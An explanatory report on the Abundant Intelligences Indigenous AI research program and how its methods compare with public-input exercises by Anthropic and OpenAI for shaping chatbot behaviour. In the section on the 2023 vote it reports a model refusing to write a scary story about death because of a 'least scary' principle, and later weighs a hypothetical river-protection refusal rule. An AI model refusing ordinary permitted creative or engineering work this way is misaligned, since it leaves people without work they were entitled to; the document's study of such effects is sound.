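- **Ka Hawaiʻi Pae ʻĀina**, at the University of Hawaiʻi–West Oʻahu, works on soil.
- **Aotearoa**, in New Zealand, holds long discussions on marae, the communal grounds of Māori tribes. It wants AI to give a joined-up view of Māori language, health and genealogy, centred on the kinship group.
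- **Wíhaŋble S'a** (Lakota for "dreamer"), Kite's centre at Bard College, works with Lakota symbols, songs and dreams.

Lewis explained the reason for this structure in The Eastern Door's *Making space for Indigenous AI*. It is easy to say you will collaborate with an Indigenous community, he said, "and then not actually do it". A permanent local group makes that harder. The structure fits Bard less well, because only one of the Wíhaŋble S’a Center's two named community partners, Forge Project, is nearby. The other is in Rapid City, South Dakota, more than 2,000 kilometres away.

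Counts of the Pods vary by source. *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 conference paper by Whaanga, Witehira and colleagues, lists three formal Pods and two in development. Hess Gallery's *Abundant Memory, Relational Intelligence* gives five by October 2025, and a month later Lewis spoke of "six main research nodes". The fifth Pod probably came from dividing the Haudenosaunee-Niitsitapi Pod, since Concordia University's *A new research program led by Concordia is Indigenizing artificial intelligence* treats that Pod's two universities as separate hosts. The sixth node may be the headquarters in Montréal.

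### Soil health as a design goal

The Hawaiian Pod has the clearest plan for building a duty to land into software. Existing AI tools recommend what farmers should plant and how to treat a field, but Lewis, Whaanga and Yolgörmez object that these tools concentrate on "extractive productivity". The Pod wants to base its own tools on two Hawaiian ideas, *aloha ʻāina* (reverence for a living landscape) and *ʻāina momona* (deliberately cultivating abundance), together with Western soil science. These tools would draw on the history of a landscape and its links to other places, which Hawaiian cultural practices preserve, and would support a relationship in which people look after the soil that feeds them.

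A hypothetical farm shows what might change. Under one plan, a field yields ten tonnes in the first year, but the soil wears out and each harvest is 5 per cent smaller than the last. Under a gentler plan, it yields eight tonnes every year. Both plans produce about 80 tonnes over ten years, but a tool that only added up the harvests would recommend the first because its total is slightly higher. By year eleven, the field would yield six tonnes under the first plan and still yield eight under the second.

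Looking further ahead would fix this particular mistake, but a good agronomist would do that anyway to protect future harvests, so it hardly needs a new philosophy of AI. The duty to land makes a difference when nobody will farm the field again. A tool with the rule "leave the soil no worse than you found it" would still advise against exhausting the soil in the final year, when a tool that counts only harvests would have no reason to. The Hawaiian material could also change what counts as "worse", for example by including mud that washes down into a fishpond, or harm to plants that chants record in that valley. A tool built on reciprocity could recommend work for the farmer, such as composting or resting a field, as well as crops to take.

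The published plan doesn't cover what to do when a family needs ten tonnes this year. Somebody still has to decide how to weigh soil against food, or whether one can be traded for the other at all.

Only the plan for the soil tool is on record, but the Pod's host laboratory, Create(x), has working software for restoring land. Hawaii Business' *High Tech Meets Hawaiian Tradition* describes its use in dry western Oʻahu, where Hawaiians once farmed in sinkholes in the ancient coral. Volunteers and students now record the plants and water there, and the software maps their observations. When the water level changed around the time of a tsunami, observers inferred that the water under the site was connected to the ocean. Community members are helping to write the rules for collecting and sharing the data.

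Other grants pay for this project, although some of the same people are involved. Kamuela Enos, who co-founded the scheme it belongs to, and Susan Crow, a natural resources specialist, were co-applicants for the Abundant Intelligences grant, according to Big Island Now's *$17M grant to improve AI through Indigenous knowledge includes UH teams*. The sinkhole software is useful evidence that the laboratory can work with a community on land, but it displays observations, which is much less than recommending what to plant.

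### Does the usual definition of intelligence leave out context?

Lewis told the New Frontiers in Research Fund that AI has an "epistemology problem" rather than an ethics problem. Epistemology is the theory of what counts as knowledge. On this view, biased systems result from engineers' starting assumptions about the mind, which are that each user is an individual who puts their own well-being first and that people can separate a text from its context without losing much.

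The program's main example is the definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in many environments, which the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published in 2007. Their mathematical version is roughly:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V is the reward the agent can expect in that environment, and K is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that could generate it. The score Υ adds up the rewards over every environment a computer could in principle simulate, giving simpler ones more weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has 1,024 times the weight of one that takes 20.

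Lewis, Whaanga and Yolgörmez like that Legg and Hutter judge an agent by its interactions with its surroundings, not by a checklist of faculties such as reasoning and planning. But Legg and Hutter still treat intelligence as a property of the agent, like its weight, whereas the program's members put relationships first.

The criticism that the definition ignores context is only partly right. An environment in the formula can contain neighbours, customs and a river, and an agent who offends everybody will probably collect very little reward. But the criticism does hold for particular places. A real Hawaiian valley would take an astronomical number of bits to describe, so an agent could do very badly there and lose almost nothing from its score. The formula also takes the rewards as given and has no term for who chose them.

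Legg and Hutter could reply that they left out particular places on purpose, because they wanted to measure generality and giving extra marks for one valley would make that measure worse.

The main disagreement is over whether people keep their intelligence when they move somewhere new. Suppose two people move to an unfamiliar reef. Within a month, one knows where the fish are and whom to ask before taking them, while the other still doesn't after a year. This is hard to explain unless the first person brought some ability with them. They may have learned it from relatives who taught them to watch and listen, as the program's members would expect, but they still had it when they arrived. On the other hand, a master fisher who moved to an office in Montréal might look slow for a year, and any measure of the fisher's intelligence there would mostly reflect the office setting.

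The program's members have a better argument against a different definition, from Stone and colleagues in 2016, in which an intelligent entity functions "appropriately and with foresight in its environment". Their argument is that nobody can say what is appropriate without knowing the people and the land. An engineer could accept that and still use Legg and Hutter's formula to measure how well a system copes with new tasks.

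Lewis goes further, saying that people in the team's own cultures would call a rational, self-serving goal-seeker selfish, foolish and "not intelligent". Legg and Hutter's agent need not be selfish, since its goal could be the health of its neighbours. But their formula would give a ruthless agent and a kind one the same score if they collected the same rewards. This is useful because people need a way to say that a machine is both very capable and very dangerous, which is harder if good conduct is part of what "intelligent" means.

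Lewis, Whaanga and Yolgörmez don't offer an alternative formula, which is consistent with their objection to a single number for all places. But this leaves an engineer with no obvious way to compare two systems.

### Does the definition's history taint it?

The second charge concerns the definition's source. Legg and Hutter quote a statement on intelligence by the psychologist Linda Gottfredson, published in the *Wall Street Journal* in 1994. Gottfredson sent it to 131 researchers, of whom 52 signed, 48 refused and 31 didn't answer. According to Lewis, Whaanga and Yolgörmez, only ten of the signatories could count as experts on measuring intelligence. Twenty had received money from the Pioneer Fund, the main funder of studies meant to prove that Black people were genetically inferior. The statement also ranks racial groups by average IQ. Legg and Hutter say only that they do not entirely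 agree with Gottfredson's definition.

That is a good reason not to present the statement as neutral science, but it is weak evidence against the formula, which contains no IQ scores, races or people. Legg and Hutter could have reached it without reading Gottfredson, and they published a collection of about seventy other definitions in the same year. Lewis, Whaanga and Yolgörmez write that the formula "relies heavily" on Gottfredson's framework, but they also credit Legg and Hutter with moving away from lists of mental faculties, and Gottfredson's definition is such a list.

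The charge is partly right. The philosopher Stephen Cave has traced how people used the idea of intelligence as one measurable quantity to justify colonial rule, and how eugenicists used intelligence tests to decide who should have children. A single scale for all minds can easily be used that way, whoever proposes it. A company might argue that its AI system scores higher than a village council and should therefore allocate the village's water. The company's mistake would be to assume that a higher score gives its system the right to decide. A relational definition of intelligence wouldn't prevent that mistake, because people could just as easily rank cultures by how relational they are.

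### From listening to a working system

The program's day-to-day method has six phases:

1. **Understand.** Researchers listen to community members and knowledge keepers and build trust. They also have to learn to understand each other, since a linguist and a computer scientist may use the same word differently.
2. **Imagine.** Communities and artists explore how their knowledge and computing might meet.
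3. **Formalize.** The team turns the knowledge into a structure that a machine can process.
4. **Develop.** The team builds datasets, models and algorithms from that structure.
5. **Implement.** Knowledge keepers and other community members try out prototypes and criticise them, and the team revises.
6. **Integrate.** The technology becomes part of what the community already does.

The phases overlap in practice. On the Hawaiian farm, the first might be a season spent working alongside the people who tend the land, and the last would come when they consulted the tool routinely. Many software projects begin at about the fourth phase, with an existing dataset.

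### Why "formalize" is the likeliest point of failure

In the first two phases, people can leave their knowledge in whatever form they hold it. In the third, Lewis, Whaanga and Yolgörmez plan to have knowledge keepers, philosophers and artists identify the main concepts and relationships, which the team will then encode. From the fourth phase on, engineers can use only what was encoded. The three researchers also point out that much of this knowledge is in songs, dances and stories instead of text. It keeps the complexity of lived experience, while Western science looks for simple principles that apply everywhere. A machine-readable structure is usually closer to the scientific approach.

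A hypothetical planting chant names the rains of one valley and gives the moon phase for planting. Only certain families may sing it, and they use it to ask the land's permission. A programmer could turn the rains into labels and the moon phase into dates, as Michelle Lee Brown did with the calendar for the Eel Elder. The families' right to the chant could become an access rule. The request for permission is much harder to encode. If the software records a "yes" whenever a farmer taps a box, asking the land's permission becomes no different from accepting a terms-of-service agreement.

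Kinship raises a similar problem. A database can record that taro is the Hawaiian people's elder brother, but that won't change how a program behaves until somebody also writes down what follows from it, such as not arguing over poi. The people who live by the custom may never have listed everything it requires. Angie Abdilla's marriage experiment failed in this way when the programmers left out death.

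The program's members have known about the difficulty from the start. According to Abundant Intelligences, the first residency, in 2023, included a discussion of what people leave out of a culture when they translate its concepts into other forms of knowledge.

Others think the whole aim is out of reach for now. *Is indigenous science really science?* (Coyne, 2026) quotes a *Science* editorial by Running Horse Collin, who concludes that there "cannot be an indigenous AI within the current AI framework". Coyne, a biologist who scorns blending Indigenous and Western science, takes the editorial's main point to be that AI can't learn from knowledge that few people have published. More recordings and transcripts would help with that, but not with the chant, where the problem is what happens to a request when it becomes data.

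Coyne defines knowledge as justified true belief, which can include the right planting date but not the act of asking permission, because asking isn't a belief. Formalising a chant could therefore preserve everything Coyne would call knowledge but lose the part that matters most to the people who sing it.

Developers could skip the table of concepts and train a model directly on recordings, as Te Hiku did with speech. The model might then pick up rhythm and tone that wouldn't be in any table. But elders couldn't read what it had learned, and it would be harder to attach conditions to any one piece of knowledge. Lewis, Whaanga and Yolgörmez want to attach such conditions in this phase, to make sure people use the knowledge only in the ways its community specifies.

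A more modest approach is to formalise less. When the question of permission came up, the soil tool could stop and give the farmer the name of the family to ask. The team could also show each formal version to a knowledge keeper who had not helped make it, before anyone trained a model on it. In the published method, community members test the result two phases later, when mistakes are harder to undo.

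### The risks the authors admit

Lewis, Whaanga and Yolgörmez say their most significant risk is that this kind of translation will fail. Combining Indigenous knowledge with computing may be too difficult, or unsuited to changing AI research in the ways they think necessary. They write that the gaps between the two kinds of knowledge "might be too wide to meaningfully bridge", though the attempt would at least show where the limits are.

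That is unusually frank for a paper that grew out of a funding application, but it doesn't say what result would show that the gap was too wide. A Pod could decide in advance, for example, to stop if knowledge keepers kept rejecting the formal versions. The paper instead lists benefits that would remain if the results fell short, including a network of relationships, more trained people and experimental models for controlling data. These benefits are worth having, but counting them as success makes it hard for the program to fail.

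They also expect difficulty maintaining relationships between communities on different continents and getting artists, scientists and programmers to work together. Many communities are reluctant to share knowledge with universities and companies that have profited from it. The program's answer is to follow the OCAP and CARE principles and to write cultural property agreements, under which a community would keep its rights, benefit directly from whatever came of its knowledge, and share the power to decide how others use it.

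Some Indigenous people would rather have nothing to do with AI. Lewis told The Eastern Door that the team are "not boosters", but that AI "is going to happen" and ignoring it would be worse. That argument is reasonable for such a small program, because the industry would hardly slow down if the program's members stayed away. But its small size also makes it harder for the program to influence AI in general, which is the subject of its third research question.

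### What existed by December 2026?

The program started slowly. Lewis told The Eastern Door, some time after November 2024, that the team had spent most of the previous year hiring staff, writing policies and setting up infrastructure. The program then had six people working at Concordia, and about a dozen more had joined the Pods in Alberta, Ontario and elsewhere. Members travelled the length of New Zealand together for about two weeks for the second annual meeting.

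Art is the best-documented result. From October 2025 to January 2026, nine artists from the Niitsitapi Pod exhibited two years of work at the University of Lethbridge's Hess Gallery. The work included virtual environments, quillwork, game design, sound and architecture. Elders and other knowledge holders advised the artists, one of whom, Serene Weasel Traveller, showed work from a completed master's degree. The gallery's account mentions interactive technologies but no new AI system.

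Kite's centre comes closer to one. Rural Intelligence's *Lakota led AI research explores ethics through Indigenous knowledge* describes its open house in March 2026. In *Cosmologyscape*, a collaboration with the artist Alisha B. Wormsley, algorithms translate people's dreams into symbols, and a machine-learning tool helps turn dreams into sculptural benches. Musicians have performed scores based on Lakota shapes. Researchers were also recording brain activity during beadwork to test whether beading produces a state like dreaming, but had no results to report. Separate grants paid for the brain-recording machine and supported *Cosmologyscape*, so this work can't be credited to the program alone. There is also no technical description showing how far Lakota knowledge shaped the algorithms, as opposed to the symbols they produce.

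The centre planned to develop sovereign storage over the following year, so that brain and dream data could stay on Indigenous land under rules made by elders. It had begun recording people's brain data before it had this storage. The storage plan is the only Pod-level data arrangement on record in any detail. The cultural property agreements and the program's own data management framework are also on record only as plans.

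The program's largest public event in 2026 was the second Indigenous AI Gathering, in July. More than 230 people attended in Montréal and over 600 watched online, according to Mila's *Building on Year One* (2026). Participants saw working prototypes made by students on a seven-week course at Mila, the program's partner, rather than by the Pods. One helps Indigenous nations assess the cumulative effects of land developments, and another gives advice on dental care. BetaKit's *How Indigenous technologists are building data sovereignty into AI* reports that the students meant them to run locally, so that no data leaves the community's network.

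The program's papers mostly describe what it intends to do. The 2024 article presents the argument and the method, and the conference paper from the same year introduces the program and the New Zealand Pod's plans. Neither reports a system that has gone through the six phases.

The table compares the six outcomes that Abundant Intelligences promised with what is on record.

| Promised | On record by December 2026 |
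|---|---|
| New methods that combine both kinds of knowledge | A six-phase method, with no published case of a Pod completing it |
| Imaginaries of future AI | A residency, an exhibition, sculptures and musical scores |
| Indigenous-centred design guidelines | A plan only |
| AI systems designed with those guidelines | A plan only; the dream tools at Bard are the nearest thing |
| A network of communities, scholars and AI researchers | Five or six Pods, annual meetings and a public gathering |
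| Many more Indigenous people trained in AI | Students and artists at several Pods, but no total; the promised summer school is on record only as a plan |

Some of the gaps are understandable, because the technical strand doesn't take the lead until March 2027. The missing guidelines are harder to excuse, because the program promised systems designed with them. Its members now have a little over two years to write the guidelines and then build something that follows them.

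## How do these processes differ from public-input exercises run by AI developers?

In a public-input exercise, an AI developer uses a survey, vote or discussion to collect outsiders' views on how its models should behave. No one in Abundant Intelligences has yet turned a community's knowledge into a working AI system. AI developers have done something comparable with the general public's opinions, which are easier to encode than knowledge such as a planting chant.

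### A thousand Americans vote on rules for a chatbot

In 2023 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a San Francisco organisation, asked American adults to "Help us pick rules for our AI chatbot!" According to *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), a survey company recruited 1,002 people who matched the US population by age, gender, income and region, but could not match them by race. Pilots without screening had attracted junk answers, so participants also had to have discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and read news about it in the past four months. The sample therefore represents Americans who were already following AI.

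Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements. The researchers supplied 21 initial statements, such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things". Anyone who had voted 30 times could add more. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything that a chatbot's rules couldn't cover, which left 275 statements.

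They turned the votes into training principles in four steps:

1. Software sorted participants into groups that voted alike. It found two.
2. For each statement, the researchers multiplied the share of the first group that agreed by the share of the second. A statement with 90 and 85 per cent support would score 0.765, and one with 95 and 70 per cent would score 0.665.
3. They kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own list of principles. This put the cut-off at 0.723.
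4. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

The result was a "Public constitution" of 75 principles. In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's training method, a model compares pairs of answers against such principles, and training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. Huang and colleagues trained one model on the Public constitution and another on Anthropic's own. They kept everything else the same, so any differences between the models should come from the principles.

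### What the votes changed

About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and tended to say what an AI should do instead of what it should avoid.

The model trained on the public's principles was less biased in all nine categories of a test of social stereotypes. The two models scored within half a percentage point of each other on general knowledge and mathematics. Human raters found them about equally helpful, and slightly preferred Anthropic's version for harmlessness.

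The two models gave noticeably different answers to some prompts. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model gave reasons why it wasn't, while the other responded that it had no view on such claims. The public's model also refused to write a very scary story about death. The researchers link the refusal to the principle "Choose the response that is least scary". The people who voted for that principle probably didn't want a chatbot to frighten anyone, but they may not have objected to horror stories.

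The researchers wrote these prompts to bring out differences, so the responses show only what can happen. The researchers had no direct measure of whether a model obeys its constitution. *C3AI* (2025), a later study of how to write such constitutions, noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model follows any specific principle.

Both were research models, but in 2024 Anthropic added one principle from this exercise, on disability, to the constitution for its product Claude 3.

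### OpenAI's grants and its survey

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began by paying others to design the public-input process. In May 2023 its *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) announced ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in deciding what rules AI should follow, "within the bounds defined by the law". The grants covered only how models behave, although OpenAI said other matters, such as AI's economic impact, could also benefit from democratic oversight, according to SiliconANGLE (2023).

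Nearly 1,000 teams from 113 countries applied. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) summarises what the ten winners learned:

- Public opinion often changed, sometimes from one day to the next.
- Some teams found that people they recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and most struggled to reach people with poor access to technology.
- A team from Rappler, a news organisation in the Philippines, had trouble transcribing discussions in Tagalog, Binisaya and Hiligaynon because tools such as OpenAI's Whisper handled these languages badly.
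- One team produced guidelines that more than 72 per cent of Democrats, Republicans and independents supported, even on vaccine information. But every session also included a few people who thought it was always wrong to stop an AI from answering certain questions, and majority voting overruled them.

OpenAI then set up a "Collective Alignment" team to build public input into its models. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English. OpenAI wanted to compare their views with the Model Spec, its published document on how its models should behave.

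Each participant saw between five and twenty prompts on subjects where people disagree, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their choices. Participants didn't read the Model Spec, but OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to it. The two sets of rankings agreed about 80 per cent of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

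The 80 per cent figure is hard to interpret because OpenAI had already trained the ranking model on data about human preferences, and acknowledges that this probably affected how the model read the Model Spec. The figure therefore partly measures how well that earlier training worked.

Researchers and AI models then proposed changes to the Model Spec, and OpenAI reviewed the proposals internally. It adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. It didn't check with the participants that the proposals matched what they had meant.

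### Interviews and religious traditions

Later exercises were less like votes. Over one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited Claude's users to discuss their hopes and fears about AI with an AI interviewer. Nearly 81,000 people took part, from 159 countries and in 70 languages, according to *What 81,000 people want from AI*, which Anthropic published in March 2026. According to Anthropic's *Societal Impacts*, findings from its research on users feed into changes to Claude's behaviour. This connects public input to the model less directly than in 2023, when voters could look for their own statements in the list of principles.

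In January 2026 Anthropic also replaced Claude's list of principles with a long document that explains the reasons behind them. *Claude's new constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) calls the document a crucial part of training that "directly shapes Claude's behavior". By October the company was consulting clergy and philosophers. Al Bayan's *بحثاً عن ضمير للآلة.. «أنثروبيك» تستعين برجال الدين والفلاسفة* (2026) reports that more than 15 religious and cultural traditions were contributing to Claude's "moral formation", and describes a dinner in San Francisco attended by Rabbi Mois Navon, an Orthodox Jewish researcher.

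OpenAI has also continued its public-input work. In a 2026 account of the Model Spec, it wrote that it was investing in collective alignment "to help keep humanity in control" of how people use AI and how AI behaves.

The consultation with religious traditions is the closest of these to the Honolulu workshops, because people take part as members of a tradition with its own teachings. But an anthropologist in Fortune's *Tech leaders want to use religion to teach AI right from wrong* (2026) warns that this approach can favour some traditions and distort others. The Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group tried to reduce that risk by having an Indigenous majority at its workshops.

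### Point by point

| | Developers' exercises | Honolulu workshops |
|---|---|---|
| Who convenes and pays | The developer, sometimes with a partner | Mostly Indigenous organisers, paid for mainly by Canadian research funds |
| Who takes part | A sample of adults, or users of the product | Invited technologists, artists, scholars and knowledge keepers, most of them Indigenous |
| The question | How should this model behave? | What should our relationship with AI be? |
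| How people answer | Usually alone and anonymously | Together, as members of communities they don't claim to represent |
| Disagreement | The developer looks for what most people share | Contributors publish different views side by side |
| Output | Training principles, or changes to a company's rules | Guidelines, essays, stories, art and a prototype |
| Control over what people share | The developer holds the data and may publish it | Participants keep the recordings private and review the text |
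| Who must act | Nobody, though the developer can do so at once | Nobody outside the group; communities may endorse the ideas |

The table leaves out some variation. Several of OpenAI's grant teams had people discuss the issues together, and two found that taking part made people more confident that the public could help guide AI. A technology company was among the supporters of the Indigenous-led workshops.

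Both the Indigenous-led workshops and the developers' exercises also mostly left out people who want nothing to do with AI. In 2023, Anthropic screened out anyone who hadn't recently read about and discussed generative AI, and its 2025 interviews reached only Claude users. The Honolulu workshops were also unlikely to include someone like an elder who refuses to own a phone.

### What the participants couldn't vote on

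Anthropic told participants in 2023 that it was designing a chatbot and wanted rules for it. Participants could restrict the chatbot as much as they liked, and one proposed that "AI should not give advice", which got too little support. But they had no way to decide whether Anthropic should build the chatbot, who should own it, or where the metal for its processors should come from. The researchers would probably have removed a statement on any of these as irrelevant, because the chatbot couldn't satisfy it by choosing one answer over another. They had already rejected "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model couldn't do that.

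Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't cover a company's organisational decisions or governance, and that it could do harm by distracting people from them.

Narrow questions are more practical because a thousand strangers can vote on whether a chatbot should admit its mistakes without first agreeing about capitalism or whether stones have spirits. The Honolulu participants had a much broader question, and after two days some felt they had barely started.

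The processes differ most clearly on what an AI system is. One principle in the Public constitution is to prefer the answer that "demonstrates that AI is being used as a tool". Another is that AI should act as "humanity's helpers". Anthropic's own list included a preference for answers that were "least intended to build a relationship with the user". In Honolulu, by contrast, participants left open whether an AI system might be a relation. The helpers described in the Public constitution resemble the *skabe*, except that people have no obligations to them in return.

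The vote suggests that many Americans want AI to stay a tool. It doesn't quite show that the public considered the question and chose the tool, as a developer might claim, because participants never heard the argument for kinship and the instructions had already described the AI as a product. Still, a developer that trained a general-purpose chatbot to present itself as a relative would be ignoring what those Americans want, and might also mislead lonely people.

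The workshops had a premise of their own, since Michelle Lee Brown's futuring exercise took it for granted that communities would have AI.

### What happens to small peoples in a large sample?

A sample of 1,002 adults that matched the US population would include about 20 Indigenous people. Suppose all 20 were in the smaller of the two opinion groups, which had 386 members in the version Huang and colleagues illustrate. If all 20 objected to a principle that 95 per cent of everyone else supported, agreement in that group would fall from 95 to about 90 per cent, and the principle would still pass easily, with a score of about 0.86.

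*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) criticises the method as a kind of majority rule, which is partly unfair. A statement had to win at least 72.3 per cent in both groups, so a bare majority wasn't enough, and a few hundred people who voted alike could block a statement everyone else liked. But the software grouped people by patterns in their votes and took no account of nations or treaties. Twenty people from a dozen peoples can't form an opinion group of their own, however strongly they object.

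One of the 21 statements that the researchers supplied was "The AI should be respectful of non-Western perspectives", which they had based on Anthropic's constitution. That constitution, written by a few employees, has four principles about avoiding offence or harm to people from non-Western or less wealthy cultures, while the Public constitution, based on input from a representative sample, has none. The Public constitution also leaves out the suggestions that an AI should prioritise marginalised communities or correct historical injustices.

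That gives minorities good reason to be wary of letting a representative sample decide, but it doesn't justify leaving everything to employees, who could delete those four principles without asking anyone.

The exercise left out a deeper disagreement. One statement put the common good above individual rights, another put individual liberty above collective welfare, and neither won over both groups. Leaving them out makes sense for a chatbot that everybody has to share, but a community that holds its knowledge and land collectively cannot be neutral between them. OpenAI likewise concentrated on preferences that people shared. Fortune quotes its chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying in 2025 that ChatGPT should reflect a "weighted average, or whatever, of humanity's moral view". In such an average, one people's rule against telling a story in summer would have almost no effect if everyone else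 had no opinion about it.

The workshops' position paper collects views without averaging them, but it doesn't report how many people hold each one. A developer would need a sample survey of Māori or Hawaiians to find out whether most of them want AI systems to be part of the circle of relationships.

### Who controls the answers?

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project published the anonymised votes and their calculations. OpenAI published its participants' answers as a dataset. Outsiders can therefore check this work, for example by recalculating which statements would have passed with a lower cut-off, but they cannot do the same for the Honolulu workshops.

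But publishing everything would have stopped some people in Honolulu from speaking. Explaining why a family visits a certain spring may reveal private knowledge, unlike voting that a chatbot should be polite. Anonymity doesn't solve this, because the knowledge belongs to the family whether or not anyone knows who revealed it.

The processes also differ in how they treat permission. Anyone may use Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* for any purpose without asking, which suits a document the company wrote itself. If it included teachings from a community whose protocol requires people to ask first, the company would have given away something it didn't own.

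### Animals, ecosystems and people not yet born

None of the 75 principles in the Public constitution mentions animals, land, water, ecosystems or future generations. The same is true of the 58 principles in the Anthropic constitution that the researchers compared it with, and of the 21 statements they supplied. The closest principles are about not threatening humanity, including one in Anthropic's list about which answer is "less risky for humanity in the long run". That principle would cover descendants if the danger were great enough to threaten the species, but it wouldn't cover damage such as a poisoned river.

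A model can still produce answers that defend animals when none of its principles mention them. When the researchers asked both models whether to ban dogfights to the death, the one trained on the public's principles answered yes, because "All dogs deserve to live freely without fear of violence". The other declined to give advice. Both constitutions include opposition to cruelty, so the wording about animals can't explain the difference, which may come from the public's preference for answers that engage with a question.

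Claude's 2026 constitution is broader because it includes the interests of non-human beings that matter morally among the things the model should weigh. These beings would include the fish in a river if they can suffer, but the river itself only if it has interests of its own. Suzanne Kite's view of stones differs from the sentience-based view on this point. Anthropic also credits several Claude models with contributing to the document, so it did consult something non-human about the values in it.

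Participants in the votes, surveys and interviews gave their own preferences, and none were asked to speak for a river, an animal or people not yet born. They could have thought of their great-grandchildren while voting, but the instructions didn't encourage this. OpenAI acknowledges a similar gap in its survey, in which people judged individual answers without having to consider wider effects on society, such as large-scale political manipulation.

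The participants in Honolulu relied on protocols for how people should behave towards a river, and didn't claim to read its mind. Their communities can question and correct those protocols, which is a response to a defender of surveys who could ask what gave the participants the right to speak for the river. A developer could borrow some of this approach without accepting that rivers are persons. For example, it could ask half the participants in a survey to answer as if they would be born beside the river in 2200, then compare the two halves to see whether the instruction changes the answers.

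### One proposal about a river

Suppose somebody proposes that "an AI should refuse work that harms a river our descendants will need".

In a vote like the one in 2023, a participant could submit the statement after voting on 30 others. The researchers would probably accept it, since it is clear enough and a chatbot can refuse. Other participants would then vote on it without being told which river the participant meant. If 90 per cent of one group and 80 per cent of the other agreed, it would score 0.72, just below the cut-off of 0.723. With 81 per cent in the second group, it would score 0.729 and pass.

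Next, the researchers would look for duplicates. In 2023 they reduced six statements about harm to three principles, one of which is that the AI shouldn't cause harm "to the user or anyone else". If they decided that the river statement made the same point and dropped it, the remaining principle wouldn't cover the river, and it would cover the descendants only if "anyone" includes people who don't exist yet. If they kept the statement, they might reword it as "Choose the response that least assists work that harms a river future generations will need".

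This would be one principle among dozens, including one about being as helpful to the user as possible. If an engineer asked for help with a drainage plan, the model would have to weigh the two against each other, because Huang and colleagues left it to resolve such conflicts. Training might also have included few examples relevant to a new principle about rivers, because they trained both models on the same set of harmful prompts without adapting it to the public's principles.

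But a researcher could test the result by writing 200 requests, half for work that would damage a river and half for harmless work nearby, and counting how often a model with the river principle and a model without it refused. If the first refused 60 of the damaging requests and the second refused 20, the proposal would have had a measurable effect. The principle could also protect rivers whose communities had never heard of the exercise.

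The proposal would be less likely to come up under OpenAI's 2025 method, because OpenAI chose the prompts and participants could express a view about rivers only if a prompt raised the subject.

In a workshop like the one in Honolulu, people would start from the words "a river" and "our descendants" and ask which river, whose descendants, and who already looks after the place. In the futuring exercise, they might imagine their community gathering at the river in 80 years with an object that helps them care for it, then work out what that object should do.

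They might well decide that refusal is the wrong duty, because the engineer could just use another AI. The AI could instead stop and send the engineer to the family responsible for that stretch of water, as the soil tool in Hawaiʻi might do with a question of permission. Somebody would probably point out that a data centre also uses water, and ask whether the AI itself harms the river. That objection could lead to a decision not to build anything, a result the voting exercise can't produce.

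The participants would then decide which of the stories about the river could be shared outside the workshop. They might publish a story, a drawing and a paragraph of guidance, and take the idea home for their communities to consider. No chatbot would have changed by then, so the engineer could still get help with the drainage plan that afternoon. Farmers upstream, who would lose water under the proposal, might not have taken part.

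The workshop would produce a much better account of what to protect than the vote would, but that account would have no effect until someone built a system that follows it. The vote would produce a weak rule that works everywhere, and that rule is worth having if the damage would start next year.

### Could a developer and a community do both?

The two methods are partly compatible. In a memo on the 2023 exercise, Anthropic suggested using the method to make models "more tailored to the needs of specific communities". For communities with little experience of AI, Huang and colleagues recommend allowing more time for discussion, explaining the technology, and adapting the process to local language and culture. OpenAI has raised the possibility of several sets of default behaviour, each based on different values. This would fit the working group's guideline on locality better than a single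 global set.

For the river, the community could first hold a workshop to decide whether it wanted an AI system at all and, if so, what the system should be for and which knowledge to keep out of it. Members could then write statements for everyone in the community to vote on, including people who dislike speaking in front of elders. A developer would train a model on the result, and members would test it with their own questions, much as Te Hiku Media tests speech recognition against the voices of its elders.

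With 200 adults in the community, nearly everyone could vote, so no sample would be needed. Participants could also handle disagreement better than in the 2023 exercise, by talking to the people who voted against a statement before dropping it.

In the public-input exercises developers have run so far, the company kept the final decision. To follow an Indigenous-led process, a developer would have to give up choosing the question and the timetable, and accept "don't build this" as an answer. It would also have to promise in advance to act on the result or explain publicly why it hadn't. It would need permission to publish the votes, and if that were refused, its research would be harder for others to check.

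A developer would have good reasons to hesitate over that last promise. A community might ask for something illegal, or for a rule that protects its own river by moving the damage to the next valley. The developer is also answerable for how its model affects everyone else. It could limit the problem by giving the community full authority over a local model and only a right to be heard on the general one.

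The community would have to make concessions as well. It would need to put some of its values into short sentences that a model can use, and something would be lost, as already happens when values are "formalized" in Abundant Intelligences. It would also have to let people measure the result and accept that a rule its elders liked might fail the test. Equal votes could conflict with protocol. If one family has the right to decide about the spring, 150 neighbours can't overrule it by voting "agree". The community could leave such matters out of the vote, though newcomers and younger people might object if too many were excluded.

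Developers' exercises cost little per participant, while a workshop requires travel, food and weeks of people's time. A company could pay for all of it, but then it would be funding a meeting where participants might tell it to stop. The community could protect itself by getting the money before the first session, with no requirement that anyone build a model.

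## Have the workshops affected how AI is built or governed elsewhere?

Outside the participants' own projects, the workshops' documented influence consists mostly of citations. No developer had agreed to act on what the Honolulu participants wrote, so any wider effect depended on outsiders choosing to use it. A citation is weak evidence that they did. An institution rewriting a rule because of the workshops would be stronger evidence, and an AI system that works differently because of them would be stronger still.

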